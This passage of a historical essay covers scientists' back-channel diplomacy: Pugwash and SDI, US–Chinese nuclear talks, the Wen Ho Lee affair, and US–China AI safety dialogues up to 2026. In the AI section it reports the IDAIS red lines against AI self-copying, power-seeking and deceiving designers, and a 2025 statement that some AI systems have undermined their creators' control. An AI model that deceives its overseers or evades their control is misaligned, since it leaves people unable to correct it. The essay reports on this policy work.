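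Andrei Sakharov, who returned from exile that December, thought the Soviet Union should drop the condition. On 11 February 1987 von Hippel and Jeremy Stone of FAS visited him in Moscow. Stone argued that Reagan's successors would abandon SDI as unaffordable, and that the United States would not break the 1972 treaty while both countries were reducing their arsenals. Sakharov said he had been thinking along the same lines. A few days later, at a scientists' forum organised by Velikhov and von Hippel, he called SDI a "Maginot Line in space", after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. Some Soviet strategists at the forum strongly criticised him. Von Hippel then presented Sakharov's recommendations to Gorbachev and a large audience in the Kremlin.

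On 26 February the Politburo agreed to negotiate separately on medium-range missiles in Europe. In a book published later that year, Gorbachev wrote that he had discussed the forum with his colleagues before they decided to "untie the Reykjavik package". In December he and Reagan signed a treaty that eliminated about 2,700 missiles.

Westwick calls the story of Sakharov's influence "mythology". Sakharov had wanted Moscow to stop tying any nuclear cuts to SDI, but the Politburo separated only the medium-range missiles, and Soviet negotiators kept linking long-range missiles to SDI until 1989. Gorbachev heard similar advice from others. In February, a group of visiting Americans that included Henry Kissinger told the chief of the Soviet general staff that the package linking missile cuts to SDI made progress impossible, according to the National Security Archive (2019). On 25 February Alexander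 Yakovlev, the former ambassador to Canada, sent Gorbachev a passionate memorandum that argued for separate talks, based mainly on an analysis of Western public opinion.

Velikhov's influence is more plausible than Sakharov's, because Velikhov had been advising Gorbachev for years. In March 1986 Gorbachev was already asking his advisers whether they should stop being so afraid of SDI. Velikhov's group persuaded him that the Soviet Union could defeat it for about a tenth of what the Americans were spending. The defence industry did not present its finished plans for countermeasures until July 1987, so in February 1987 Gorbachev must have relied largely on advice that countermeasures would work. Sakharov made the same case in public at a convenient moment, and his reputation probably made it easier to accept.

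SDI's supporters credit the programme itself with helping to end the Cold War. Gerold Yonas, its first chief scientist, has always felt that it played some part, according to an introduction to him in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Podvig's documents count against the stronger claim that SDI forced Moscow to give in. Soviet negotiators hardly changed their positions on missiles in the two years after Reagan's speech, and the dispute over SDI then held up an agreement. Gorbachev became more flexible as he worried less about SDI.

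### The prize and its critics

On 13 October 1995 the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the Peace Prize jointly to Joseph Rotblat and Pugwash for their efforts to reduce the role of nuclear weapons and eventually eliminate them. The committee's chairman, Francis Sejersted, also called the prize a protest against the nuclear tests France had just resumed (The Moscow Times, *Anti-Bomb Activist Wins Peace Nobel*). The committee was therefore honouring Pugwash at least partly as an advocate.

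American conservatives responded to it as one. Three days later, The Wall Street Journal ran a column by George Melloan titled "Oslo's Nobel Peace Message is Mostly Static". Evangelista and colleagues cite it, along with the 1961 Senate staff analysis, as an example of attacks that portrayed Pugwash as a servant of Soviet policy. According to Lenz's *Pugwash and Russell's Legacy* (1996), The New York Times quoted an American who called the scientists "dupes" of the Soviets. The conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly dismissed Pugwash as "long-moribund".

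In *Pugwashing the Truth* (1995), Eric Breindel, the editorial-page editor of the New York Post, accused Pugwash of "an all-out campaign against Star Wars" and noted that Gorbachev had used the same argument at Reykjavik. Breindel thought SDI had helped convince Gorbachev that the Cold War was lost.

Breindel was right that Pugwash and Gorbachev agreed about SDI, but the council of the American Physical Society agreed with them. Sakharov, who was no Soviet dupe, also doubted the programme, though Gorbachev feared it. Breindel also gave Pugwash too much credit for the campaign, since the Union of Concerned Scientists and the organisers of the pledge had done more of the public campaigning. The same objection applies to Pugwash's own claims. Its official history, *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, lists the 1987 missile treaty among the agreements for which Pugwash helped to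 lay the groundwork. Velikhov had taken part in Pugwash, but Velikhov's own committee and FAS organised the forum that Gorbachev credited.

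## Chinese scientists in Pugwash and in nuclear talks with Americans, 1957–2026

China sent a physicist to the first Pugwash conference, withdrew after 1960 and stayed away for twenty-five years. Soon after China returned, its bomb designers began separate talks with a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, which published almost nothing about them. Those talks continued after a spy scandal in 1999 ended a larger programme between the two countries' weapons laboratories.

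### Why China came and why it left

Zhou Peiyuan, a theoretical physicist at Peking University with a doctorate from the California Institute of Technology, attended the 1957 conference in Nova Scotia. He was the only Chinese participant at Lac Beauport in 1958 and at Baden in 1959. The historian Gordon Barrett, in the volume edited by Kraft and Sachse, found that Chinese foreign affairs officials selected, prepared and debriefed him, much as the Soviet Communist Party did with its own delegates. They justified his trips on the grounds of propaganda value.

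By autumn 1960 officials in Beijing had decided the conferences were no longer worth attending. They thought Soviet, American and British interests dominated Pugwash and that other international bodies were easier to influence. Zhou supported this view, though he may only have been going along with the politics of the time. China still sent a delegation to the Moscow conference that November, mainly to keep up the appearance of cooperation with the Soviet Union. After that it stopped answering invitations.

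The American members of the Continuing Committee had unintentionally made matters worse with their public letter about Cyrus Eaton in September 1960, which was meant to reassure people at home. Chinese officials liked Eaton, who had attacked American policy towards China after receiving the Lenin Peace Prize. In 1962 they cited the efforts to get away from him as evidence of "reactionary" American influence over Pugwash.

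### Hodgkin, Zhou and the long absence

China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964, and American Pugwash scientists wanted to discuss the test and Vietnam. Their best contact was the Oxford chemist Dorothy Hodgkin, who then held no position in Pugwash and had attended just one conference. She had visited China in 1959 and had friends there. Her husband worked for the government of Ghana, where the Chinese ambassador, Huang Hua, was one of the most influential diplomats.

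In 1965 Hodgkin and the MIT biophysicist Alexander Rich planned a small meeting in Accra, Ghana, which Ghana's academy of sciences would organise without using the name Pugwash. Ghana's president, Kwame Nkrumah, liked the idea, and Huang did not reject it. In February 1966 a coup removed Nkrumah, and the Chinese embassy closed that November. Rich was pessimistic about finding another route, and Bernard Feld was pessimistic that year about a proposed American–Chinese study group. Barrett doubts that Beijing would have accepted the Accra invitation anyway, because its officials would have recognised the Pugwash scientists even without the name and did not want to discuss China's bomb with people from the existing nuclear powers.

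The Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's campaign against supposed enemies of communism, then cut Chinese scientists off from most foreign colleagues. Zhou was repeatedly attacked for a 1972 article calling for reforms to research and universities. Hodgkin visited him in Beijing that year. In February 1977, by then president of Pugwash, she wrote encouraging him to attend the next conference. He replied that he was "very much occupied" and could not go abroad that year. Officials handled his foreign correspondence, so she could not tell how much of the answer was his own.

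In February 1979 China invaded Vietnam, which had just invaded China's ally Cambodia. Moisei Markov, who chaired the Soviet Pugwash committee, urged Pugwash's leaders to appeal to Beijing, and added that the Chinese leadership's thinking was completely at odds with what Pugwash stood for. Hodgkin, Feld and Martin Kaplan did not want the Soviets to use Pugwash in their quarrel with China. They offered instead to bring Chinese, Vietnamese, American and Soviet scientists together in London. Zhou insisted on discussing only the conflict between Vietnam and Cambodia, while the Vietnamese ambassador in Paris wanted Chinese troops to leave Vietnam first, so the meeting never happened.

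On 13 July 1979 Kaplan arranged to run into Zhou in the canteen of CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Zhou took him aside, supposedly to explain that he was too busy to meet, and they talked for less than eight minutes. Zhou said that China's return would cause great difficulties for Pugwash and the host country for now, but that China might soon come to one of the large conferences. He said Chinese scientists were unlikely to attend small meetings about a particular crisis, which Pugwash had been proposing since 1965. He suggested private conversations at big physics conferences instead, preferably with only two countries involved.

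Kaplan learned more in those few minutes than Pugwash had from years of formal invitations, and he could hardly have done so without personal ties. Victor Weisskopf, who introduced the two men, had known Zhou since the 1957 conference. But the Chinese government still decided when its scientists would return, and they didn't return for another six years.

By 1985 the Chinese government was preparing a peace campaign for a United Nations year of peace, and Zhou became president of a new disarmament association. That July he led a delegation to the Pugwash conference in Campinas, Brazil. The delegation included Huang Zuqia, a physicist who had helped develop China's hydrogen bomb, and a representative of an association with ties to the Party's foreign affairs department. The Chinese embassy sent an observer. Zhou gave a speech for the thirtieth anniversary of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto,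 but most of the speech was about Chinese policy, including the pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. He then joined the Pugwash Council, and in 1991 Pugwash met in Beijing.

### Panofsky's seminar

The National Academy's Committee on International Security and Arms Control had been meeting Soviet scientists since 1981. Its chairman, the particle physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, was also advising China on a collider in Beijing. On 23 May 1988 he held a seminar on arms control at the institute that was building it. The only other American there was an undergraduate who took notes. About thirty Chinese scientists and analysts came, including Yu Min, the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb.

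The historian Zuoyue Wang (2019) reconstructs the visit in *Controlled Exchanges*, partly from Panofsky's diary, in which Panofsky called the guest list "somewhat frightening". Zhou Peiyuan was expected but did not appear. Wang suggests that Zhou represented China's interest in arms control to the public, while the people who built the weapons handled discussions like this one.

Panofsky told the Chinese participants that his committee's meetings produced no communiqués, joint statements or public reports. Private foundations and the Academy's general funds paid for the work, and the committee kept the US government fully informed. Asked about other channels, he mentioned Pugwash, but said that such groups also had "a public relations purpose". He said his own committee had to avoid influencing public opinion so that its members could speak frankly. One Chinese participant pointed out that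 if they accepted money from their government, they would not be speaking as independent scientists. Panofsky replied that he knew the two sides were not alike but thought the talks worthwhile anyway.

Zhu Guangya, who had organised China's bomb project and could approve further talks, stayed away. In 1946 the Chinese government of the time had sent him to the United States to learn how to make atomic bombs. T. D. Lee, a student sent with him, later won a Nobel Prize and became a friend of Panofsky's. Lee arranged for Zhu and Panofsky to have lunch the next day. Zhu mentioned "political sensitivity" but promised to do his best. He needed clearance from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces.

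The first formal meeting took place in Beijing on 7 and 8 October 1988, with six Chinese participants. Every night they reported to Zhu, who suggested questions to ask and opinions to express. At the closing banquet, Panofsky began telling Zhu what had happened and was puzzled that Zhu did not want the details.

These participants were under at least as much control as the Soviet scientists at Pugwash. In May several explained Chinese policy but none directly questioned any of it, whereas Panofsky criticised American nuclear doctrine in front of them. The talks still had some value. China's official position was that it would join arms control talks only after the superpowers stopped testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and made deep cuts. In October the Americans heard in several private conversations that this position had softened. They also heard technical reasoning behind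 Chinese views. The weapons scientist Hu Side said a ban on tests above ten kilotons would mean little, because the part of a bomb that caused most difficulty usually had a smaller yield.

In 1991 China set up the Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control, a permanent counterpart to Panofsky's committee, with Zhu as chairman. That October he took the group to Irvine, California, on his first visit to the United States since 1950. Zhu, who had spent his career making nuclear weapons, said there that people had exaggerated their military significance.

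### Results, including a glossary

Panofsky believed the talks had helped persuade China to stop demanding a right to "peaceful" nuclear explosions, a demand it had dropped by the time it signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. The physicist He Zuoxiu, who had argued with Panofsky about the explosions, changed his mind, but said he did so because he had recognised the pollution they would cause. Richard Garwin, the committee's longest-serving member, credited the talks with China's signature on the treaty itself, though he had judged the Pugwash conferences much more harshly in 1967.

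These claims are hard to check. The rule against public reports encouraged frankness, but it also means that most of the evidence comes from participants' diaries and memories. China also had other reasons to sign. Zhu and his colleagues had foreseen a test ban, and in 1992 they persuaded their government to speed up testing before one arrived. On 29 July 1996, hours after the last explosion in the series, China announced that it would stop testing. By then it had tested smaller warheads.

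The most tangible result is a book, an English–Chinese and Chinese–English glossary of nuclear security terms that the two groups published in 2008. Neither government had to change a policy to accept it, and anyone can see what the scientists agreed on.

### Visits between the weapons laboratories

American and Chinese weapons scientists had meanwhile been visiting each other's laboratories. The two governments signed a science agreement in 1979 that covered civilian research, but the exchanges also brought senior weapons scientists together, according to AFSA's *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes a dinner in Washington that January at which Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, told a Chinese guest that he was interested in "defense science". Agnew did not know that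 the guest, Wang Ganchang, had led the experimental work on China's bomb.

In 1982 Agnew, by then in private industry, visited the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur and took home pieces of rock for Los Alamos to analyse. His hosts wanted American help with electronic locks that prevent unauthorised detonation, the kind of device Donald Brennan had sketched for Lev Artsimovich in 1962. Officials in Washington refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it.

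Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, helped turn these visits into an official programme in 1994. The physicist Yang Fujia, who had arranged many of them, advised him to approach either the weapons laboratory as a scientist or the military authorities as an official, with "no mixing". The US government mixed the two roles anyway by having officials from six government bodies supervise the scientists. The officials kept the work mostly to guarding nuclear materials and preventing their spread. In June 1998 the two sides demonstrated a system in Beijing for protecting and tracking such materials.

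### The Cox Report and Wen Ho Lee

In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, a warhead for American submarine missiles. In 1998 the House created a committee, chaired by Christopher Cox, to investigate the transfer of missile technology, and the committee took up the case. It completed the classified version of its report in January 1999 and concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads.

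On 6 March 1999 The New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced the dismissal of Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors accused Lee of transferring restricted files to an easily accessible computer but never charged him with spying. They persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement. Lee pleaded guilty to one felony count, and the judge apologised when releasing him. The newspaper later admitted that its coverage had fallen short of its standards. Hecker, who ran the laboratory for more than a decade and so has an interest in its reputation, says nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage there, though he calls Lee's security violations "egregious".

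The suspicion of China was justified even if the case against Lee was weak. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that Chinese spies had obtained classified warhead information, which had probably sped up China's weapons work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information in its own designs than copied American ones. It also urged the government to assess both the benefits and the risks of laboratory contacts. The official exchange programme cannot have been the source of the W-88 information, because the informant came forward in 1995, before the programme's workshops began in 1996, but the earlier visits are harder to rule out.

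Contact between the weapons laboratories stopped. American agencies and Congress discouraged it, and China broke off relations with the US Energy Department's laboratories for several years. In 2004 Hu Side told Hecker that China's weapons scientists could resume contact only if an American official wrote that the past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". The Bush administration was willing to say "legal" but not "beneficial", and no later administration sent the letter either.

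The wording mattered because the Cox Report had also humiliated the Chinese scientists. Newspapers in China repeated its accusations, and some of the country's most honoured weapons pioneers found that even family and friends believed they had copied American bombs. Hu said the report had damaged him personally.

### What the quiet format protected

The Academy's talks continued after 1999, as did meetings that the Stanford political scientist John Lewis held with Chinese nuclear experts. The laboratory programme was more vulnerable because its American participants were weapons scientists at government laboratories. An accusation of spying could do them far more harm, and officials could stop the programme. The Academy's committee was privately funded and had no secret facilities to show anyone. Discretion is unlikely to explain the difference, because the laboratory programme had not campaigned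 for anything either.

Discretion helped more with the problem of one-sided public statements, which had damaged Pugwash's standing at the State Department in the 1960s. Zhu's delegates were no freer than the Soviet delegates had been to criticise their own government, but the two sides had no joint text to argue over, so the Americans could hear the official Chinese position without endorsing it. The Chinese authorities also knew that nobody would quote their scientists in a press release.

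But programmes that work quietly have few defenders when they get into trouble. In Hecker's judgement, the cooperation did improve the guarding of Chinese nuclear material, but the improvements were not well enough known to persuade the Bush administration that it had been beneficial. In 2020, Brad Roberts of the Livermore laboratory reviewed several semi-official nuclear dialogues with China. According to Hecker, Roberts concluded that they had improved each side's understanding of the other's doctrine and terms but had not produced lasting changes in policy.

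### What remains in 2025 and 2026

One of those dialogues began in 2004 and let serving officials and officers attend in a private capacity, a format called Track 1.5. A Pentagon agency paid for almost all of it, according to Pacific Forum (2024), one of the organisers. The Chinese partners were think tanks affiliated with the army and the Foreign Ministry (Santoro 2022, *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*). Both governments' involvement in this dialogue was acknowledged, whereas in 1967 the mere possibility of CIA money had alarmed American Pugwash scientists.

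According to Evangelista and colleagues, Italian Pugwash members founded ISODARCO, a school on disarmament, in 1966, and it has run many seminars in China. Hu Side organised conferences with it every two years. Chinese organisers have tried to train successors. Gregory Kulacki, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes nuclear talks in Shanghai at which the Chinese organisers insisted on a 90-minute session for young scholars despite American objections.

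These meetings have become harder to hold. Hecker moved to Stanford in 2005 and ran workshops with Chinese weapons scientists, but after 2013 China severely restricted the scientists' foreign travel, so most of the workshops took place in Beijing until the pandemic interrupted them. The National Academies' undated summary, *CISAC Security Dialogues*, lists the committee's China talks on nuclear weapons and on cyber security as still in progress but gives no dates for recent meetings. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026) recommends more unofficial dialogue to reduce the risk of nuclear war. The Academy also worked with Harvard's Project on Managing the Atom on a five-day event in July 2025.

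In July 2026 Hecker described military and technical cooperation between the United States and China on nuclear matters as "essentially nonexistent" and unofficial dialogue as limited. By then China may have had as many as 600 nuclear warheads, up from a few hundred. A recent congressional report, *Containment Breach*, accuses the Energy Department of letting China exploit American research. Hecker thinks it sounds "alarmingly like the Cox Report".

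## Dialogues between American and Chinese AI scientists, 2019–2026

American and Chinese experts began unofficial talks about artificial intelligence in 2019, while their nuclear talks were becoming harder to hold. Diplomats call such meetings Track II dialogues. Participants discuss policy without representing their governments, though some report back to them. The best documented are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), at which Chinese and Western scientists have met five times since 2023 and issued a public statement each time. The two governments also discuss AI directly, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

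### Channels that publish little

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing started a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. Its leading figures were John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The sessions were private, but in December 2020 Allen and Fu published their views side by side in the magazine Noema. Fu later signed three of the IDAIS statements.

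Some of the companies building advanced AI took part in separate talks. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened the meetings, and American, British and Chinese officials knew about them. It is not publicly known what those officials learned from the meetings.

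*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) mentions two other contacts: Yale Law School's dialogue with legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and Henry Kissinger's 2023 discussion of AI risks with President Xi Jinping. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, also convenes Track II dialogues, according to the author's note in Singer and Munga's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

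### The five IDAIS meetings

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first IDAIS meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Bengio, of the University of Montreal, and Yao, of Tsinghua, had both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Russell was a professor at Berkeley, and Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, had founded an AI institute at Tsinghua. The research organisation FAR.AI ran the event with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, according to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

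The scientists released their statement on 31 October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. They called on governments to require developers to register advanced models, submit to outside audits and have procedures for immediately shutting down an unsafe system (IDAIS, 2023). They also asked developers and government agencies to spend more on safety research.

The second meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, with the Beijing Academy of AI as partner. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the scientists proposed five things that no AI system should do:

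- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions to increase its own power unduly
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines

To enforce these lines, the scientists wanted governments to register the largest models and training runs. A country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to world markets. The burden would be on developers to show that their systems were safe. The scientists also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

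On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads in a closed session. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). This is the organisers' account of their own event, and the officials were unlikely to criticise the proposals openly while hosting famous foreign guests.

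In Venice that September, the scientists worked on how to enforce the red lines. They asked for an international body to bring together national AI safety authorities and ensure that states adopted a minimum set of precautions, including incident reporting. A developer whose model came close to a red line would have to submit a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the chance of harm was low. States could require independent experts to approve it before training continued. The scientists also wanted new funds for safety and verification research. These would eventually grow to a third of global spending on AI research and development. Policymakers, including the former Irish president Mary Robinson, joined them on the second day.

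The fourth meeting, in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, dealt with deception. The scientists wrote that some AI systems had already shown that they could and would undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They called for mandatory safety testing before and after release, and for red lines whose observance outsiders could verify. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, they then presented this statement, too, to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. The timing was convenient because the World AI Conference, which Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes as China's flagship AI event, opened in the same city the day after the meeting ended. Premier Li Qiang gave the opening remarks.

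The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Its statement was mostly about people who misuse AI, whereas the earlier statements had dealt largely with AI systems that escape human control. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the full text in both languages. The scientists predicted that within a year, criminals and terrorists with very limited resources would gain some of the hacking abilities that only states used to have. They also expected biological attacks to become easier, though more slowly.

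The London statement has the most specific requests so far. It asks governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to put them into a legal agreement instead of relying on voluntary promises. Under its proposals, trusted defenders would get the strongest models early, so they can repair weaknesses before attackers find them, and companies that make DNA to order would have to screen for dangerous sequences. It also asks the leading AI countries, especially the United States and China, to share information about AI-enabled cyber threats.

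Misuse by criminals is an easier subject for a joint statement than most, because neither government wants it or has to accept blame for it. The Beijing and London texts do not criticise any government by name, so they avoid the complaint American officials made about Pugwash's statements in the 1960s. They also leave out the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which are among the AI issues the two countries dispute most bitterly.

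### Who takes part and who pays

A small organisation, the Safe AI Forum, runs the dialogues. It began in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI, which handled its money and legal status, and has since become an independent non-profit (FAR.AI, *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, 2025). The Packard Foundation, an American charity, gave $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 (Packard Foundation, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*). It is less clear who paid for the first three meetings. Local partners help host the meetings. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, provided its building in Venice, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute were partners in Shanghai.

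The organisers list 19 signatories for the first statement, four of them from Chinese institutions. They list 32 for the Shanghai statement, about half of them from Chinese institutions. The same few people sign repeatedly, including Yao, Zhang and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who specialises in AI governance.

Many signatories are not independent academics. The heads of the Chinese AI companies Zhipu AI and RealAI signed in Beijing, as did the head of research at TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. Two of the Shanghai signatories work for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry. They may well pass on what they hear, as Western government insiders did at Pugwash.

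The organisers do not explain how they choose the Chinese participants. Yao and Zhang, who helped to found the series, presumably suggest names, and the Chinese partner institutions may do so too. It is also unknown whether participants need official permission, receive instructions or file reports afterwards. The Soviet instructions to Pugwash delegates became public only when historians gained access to the archives, so the lack of similar documents about IDAIS is weak evidence that no such instructions exist. Senior officials attended the Beijing and Shanghai sessions, which suggests that the Chinese authorities approve of the meetings.

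IDAIS has met in Britain, China and Italy, but never in the United States. Its scientists have twice gone straight from their discussions to a session with senior Chinese officials, and the organisers describe no equivalent session with the American government. IDAIS appears to have better access to the Chinese government than to the American one, though American participants may have their own contacts in Washington.

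### Comparisons with Pugwash

The Beijing statement appeals to the Cold War, when "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema, names Pugwash directly in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which begins with the Russell-Einstein Manifesto and describes IDAIS as a "similarly urgent exchange across divides". Gardels also co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting, so his view is closer to an organiser's than a reporter's.

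Gardels credits Pugwash with influencing several arms control treaties, but the best evidence of influence comes from the smaller SADS meetings, which published nothing. IDAIS has instead adopted Pugwash's more public practices, with famous participants and a statement after every meeting.

He also hopes that the "ethical weight of a group of disinterested scientists" can restrain companies and security officials. But some of the signatories run or work for the companies that would have to obey the rules, so they are hardly disinterested. Their involvement could make the meetings more useful, because a company head can act on an agreement without waiting for a government. It also lets critics object that they have a financial stake in the outcome, which was rarely true of the physicists at Pugwash, few of whom stood to make money from nuclear weapons.

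### Choosing topics for a dialogue

Two studies from 2025 examine what American and Chinese experts could usefully discuss. Both have authors from the Safe AI Forum, so they partly reflect the dialogue organisers' search for an agenda.

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for subjects on which the two countries already agreed. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that companies publish with new models. They read the documents in the original languages and left out international declarations, because they wanted to know what each country told its own people. They marked 430 passages and sorted them by the risk or type of regulation each discussed.

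Two of the researchers then separately graded how far the countries agreed on each topic and settled differences between their grades by discussion. They called the overlap strong if most or all of the passages matched, moderate if the countries shared an idea but differed on important points, and weak if most of the evidence showed different understandings or priorities.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
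|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users not knowing how a system works; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Bias; systems that fail in unusual conditions; unexplainable decisions; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Testing; deliberate attempts to break a model; outside audits; licensing; labelling AI-made content |
| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on data and computing power; legal liability; trial schemes |

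Strong agreement was easiest to find on the least contentious topics. "Moderate" agreement on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to make a weapon, could conceal differences. Two experts could agree that models need testing for chemical risks but have quite different tests in mind. In American documents, the question was whether a model made a biological or chemical weapon easier to build than the internet already did. One Chinese test covered hazardous chemicals but classed them as illegal content, along with gambling and pornography.

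Siddiqui and colleagues proposed different topics for different forums. They wanted governments to discuss tests for capabilities that threaten national security, and how to keep advanced AI away from criminals and terrorists. Standards bodies could deal with ordinary product safety. Track II groups could discuss newer ideas that governments were not ready to negotiate, such as registering models above a certain amount of computing power. They suggested that IDAIS discuss how AI could help with safety work.

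Part of the analysis is out of date. Most of the American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. The researchers did not measure how consistently different readers sorted the same passages. They warned that the topics two countries agree on are not necessarily the ones most worth discussing.

The study also helps in judging how independent the Chinese scientists were. In the 2024 documents, American authors discussed AI systems that copy themselves or evade human control far more than Chinese authors did. Yet in March 2024 more than a dozen people from Chinese institutions signed a statement that put self-copying first. They therefore did more than repeat their government's published policy, unlike the Soviet scientists whom Moscow told to demand a test ban in 1958. Officials may still have approved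 the text, since a government can allow scientists to go further than it does itself.

### Research that rivals could share

Joint research raises a problem that conversation mostly avoids, because work meant to make AI safer can also make it more powerful. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, makes it better behaved but also more useful. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined four types of research that others had already begun or recommended. They asked the same four questions about each:

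1. Would the work push forward the most advanced AI in the world?
2. Would it help the rival more than one's own country?
3. Would it expose sensitive information?
4. Would it give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software?

They answered by reasoning through examples, without experiments or numerical scores. They considered only the risks of cooperating and left the benefits for later work.

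Bucknall and colleagues rated verification favourably. It means checking a claim already made, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. An inspector can confirm that figure without learning how to build the model. The researchers compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with cameras of an agreed sharpness. However, inspectors in a data centre might see how its security works, and a country that helped design the checking tool could build in a way to cheat. The researchers suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find the flaws.

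Shared protocols also looked fairly safe. These are written procedures for tasks such as reporting accidents or protecting a model from theft. They mostly record what both sides already know, and neither side needs access to the other's systems to write them. The main risk is political, since governments and companies often push for standards that favour their own products.

Shared infrastructure, such as software or computing power for safety research, was harder to recommend because the same resources can be used to build more capable systems. Joint evaluations were also more difficult. For example, testers need to know a lot about biological weapons to check whether a model could help make one. The researchers did not rule out either kind of work.

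One of their historical examples is the kind of weapon lock that Donald Brennan had sketched at Pugwash. They write that the United States shared a basic design with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. The design was simple enough to explain without revealing how the bombs worked, and each country was safer if the other used it. Few AI safety methods are known to meet both conditions so clearly.

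### What the governments have agreed

Official talks began at about the same time as IDAIS. In November 2023 both countries signed the British summit's declaration, and Biden and Xi discussed AI at a separate meeting. Officials held a dedicated dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, unrelated to the company meetings there the year before. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

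The second Trump administration avoided the word "safety" at first. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" was no way to win in AI. But contacts with China continued, largely through the US Treasury. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026) reports that American and Chinese teams discussed AI during their trade consultations in September 2026.

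Later that month Xi visited the White House, where the two presidents agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they also agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans in a speech on 10 November, reported in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. This exchange could stay close to what Bucknall and colleagues call protocols if neither government had to show the other its results on weapons.

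The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes well beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a plan in advance.

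Much of the rest is also vague. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Relations could also worsen again. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American restrictions on AI chips among the threats to the détente.

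### Looking for an idea that reached policy

The incident channel resembles what the scientists had asked for. They proposed incident reporting in Venice in 2024. In London, five months before the presidents' agreement, they asked the leading AI countries to share information about threats and to require testing before release. But timing is the only evidence of a connection. In London the scientists were mainly worried about attacks by criminals and terrorists, whereas Bessent described a channel through which each country would warn the other about its own models. Governments had also used hotlines since the 1960s and did not need scientists to suggest one.

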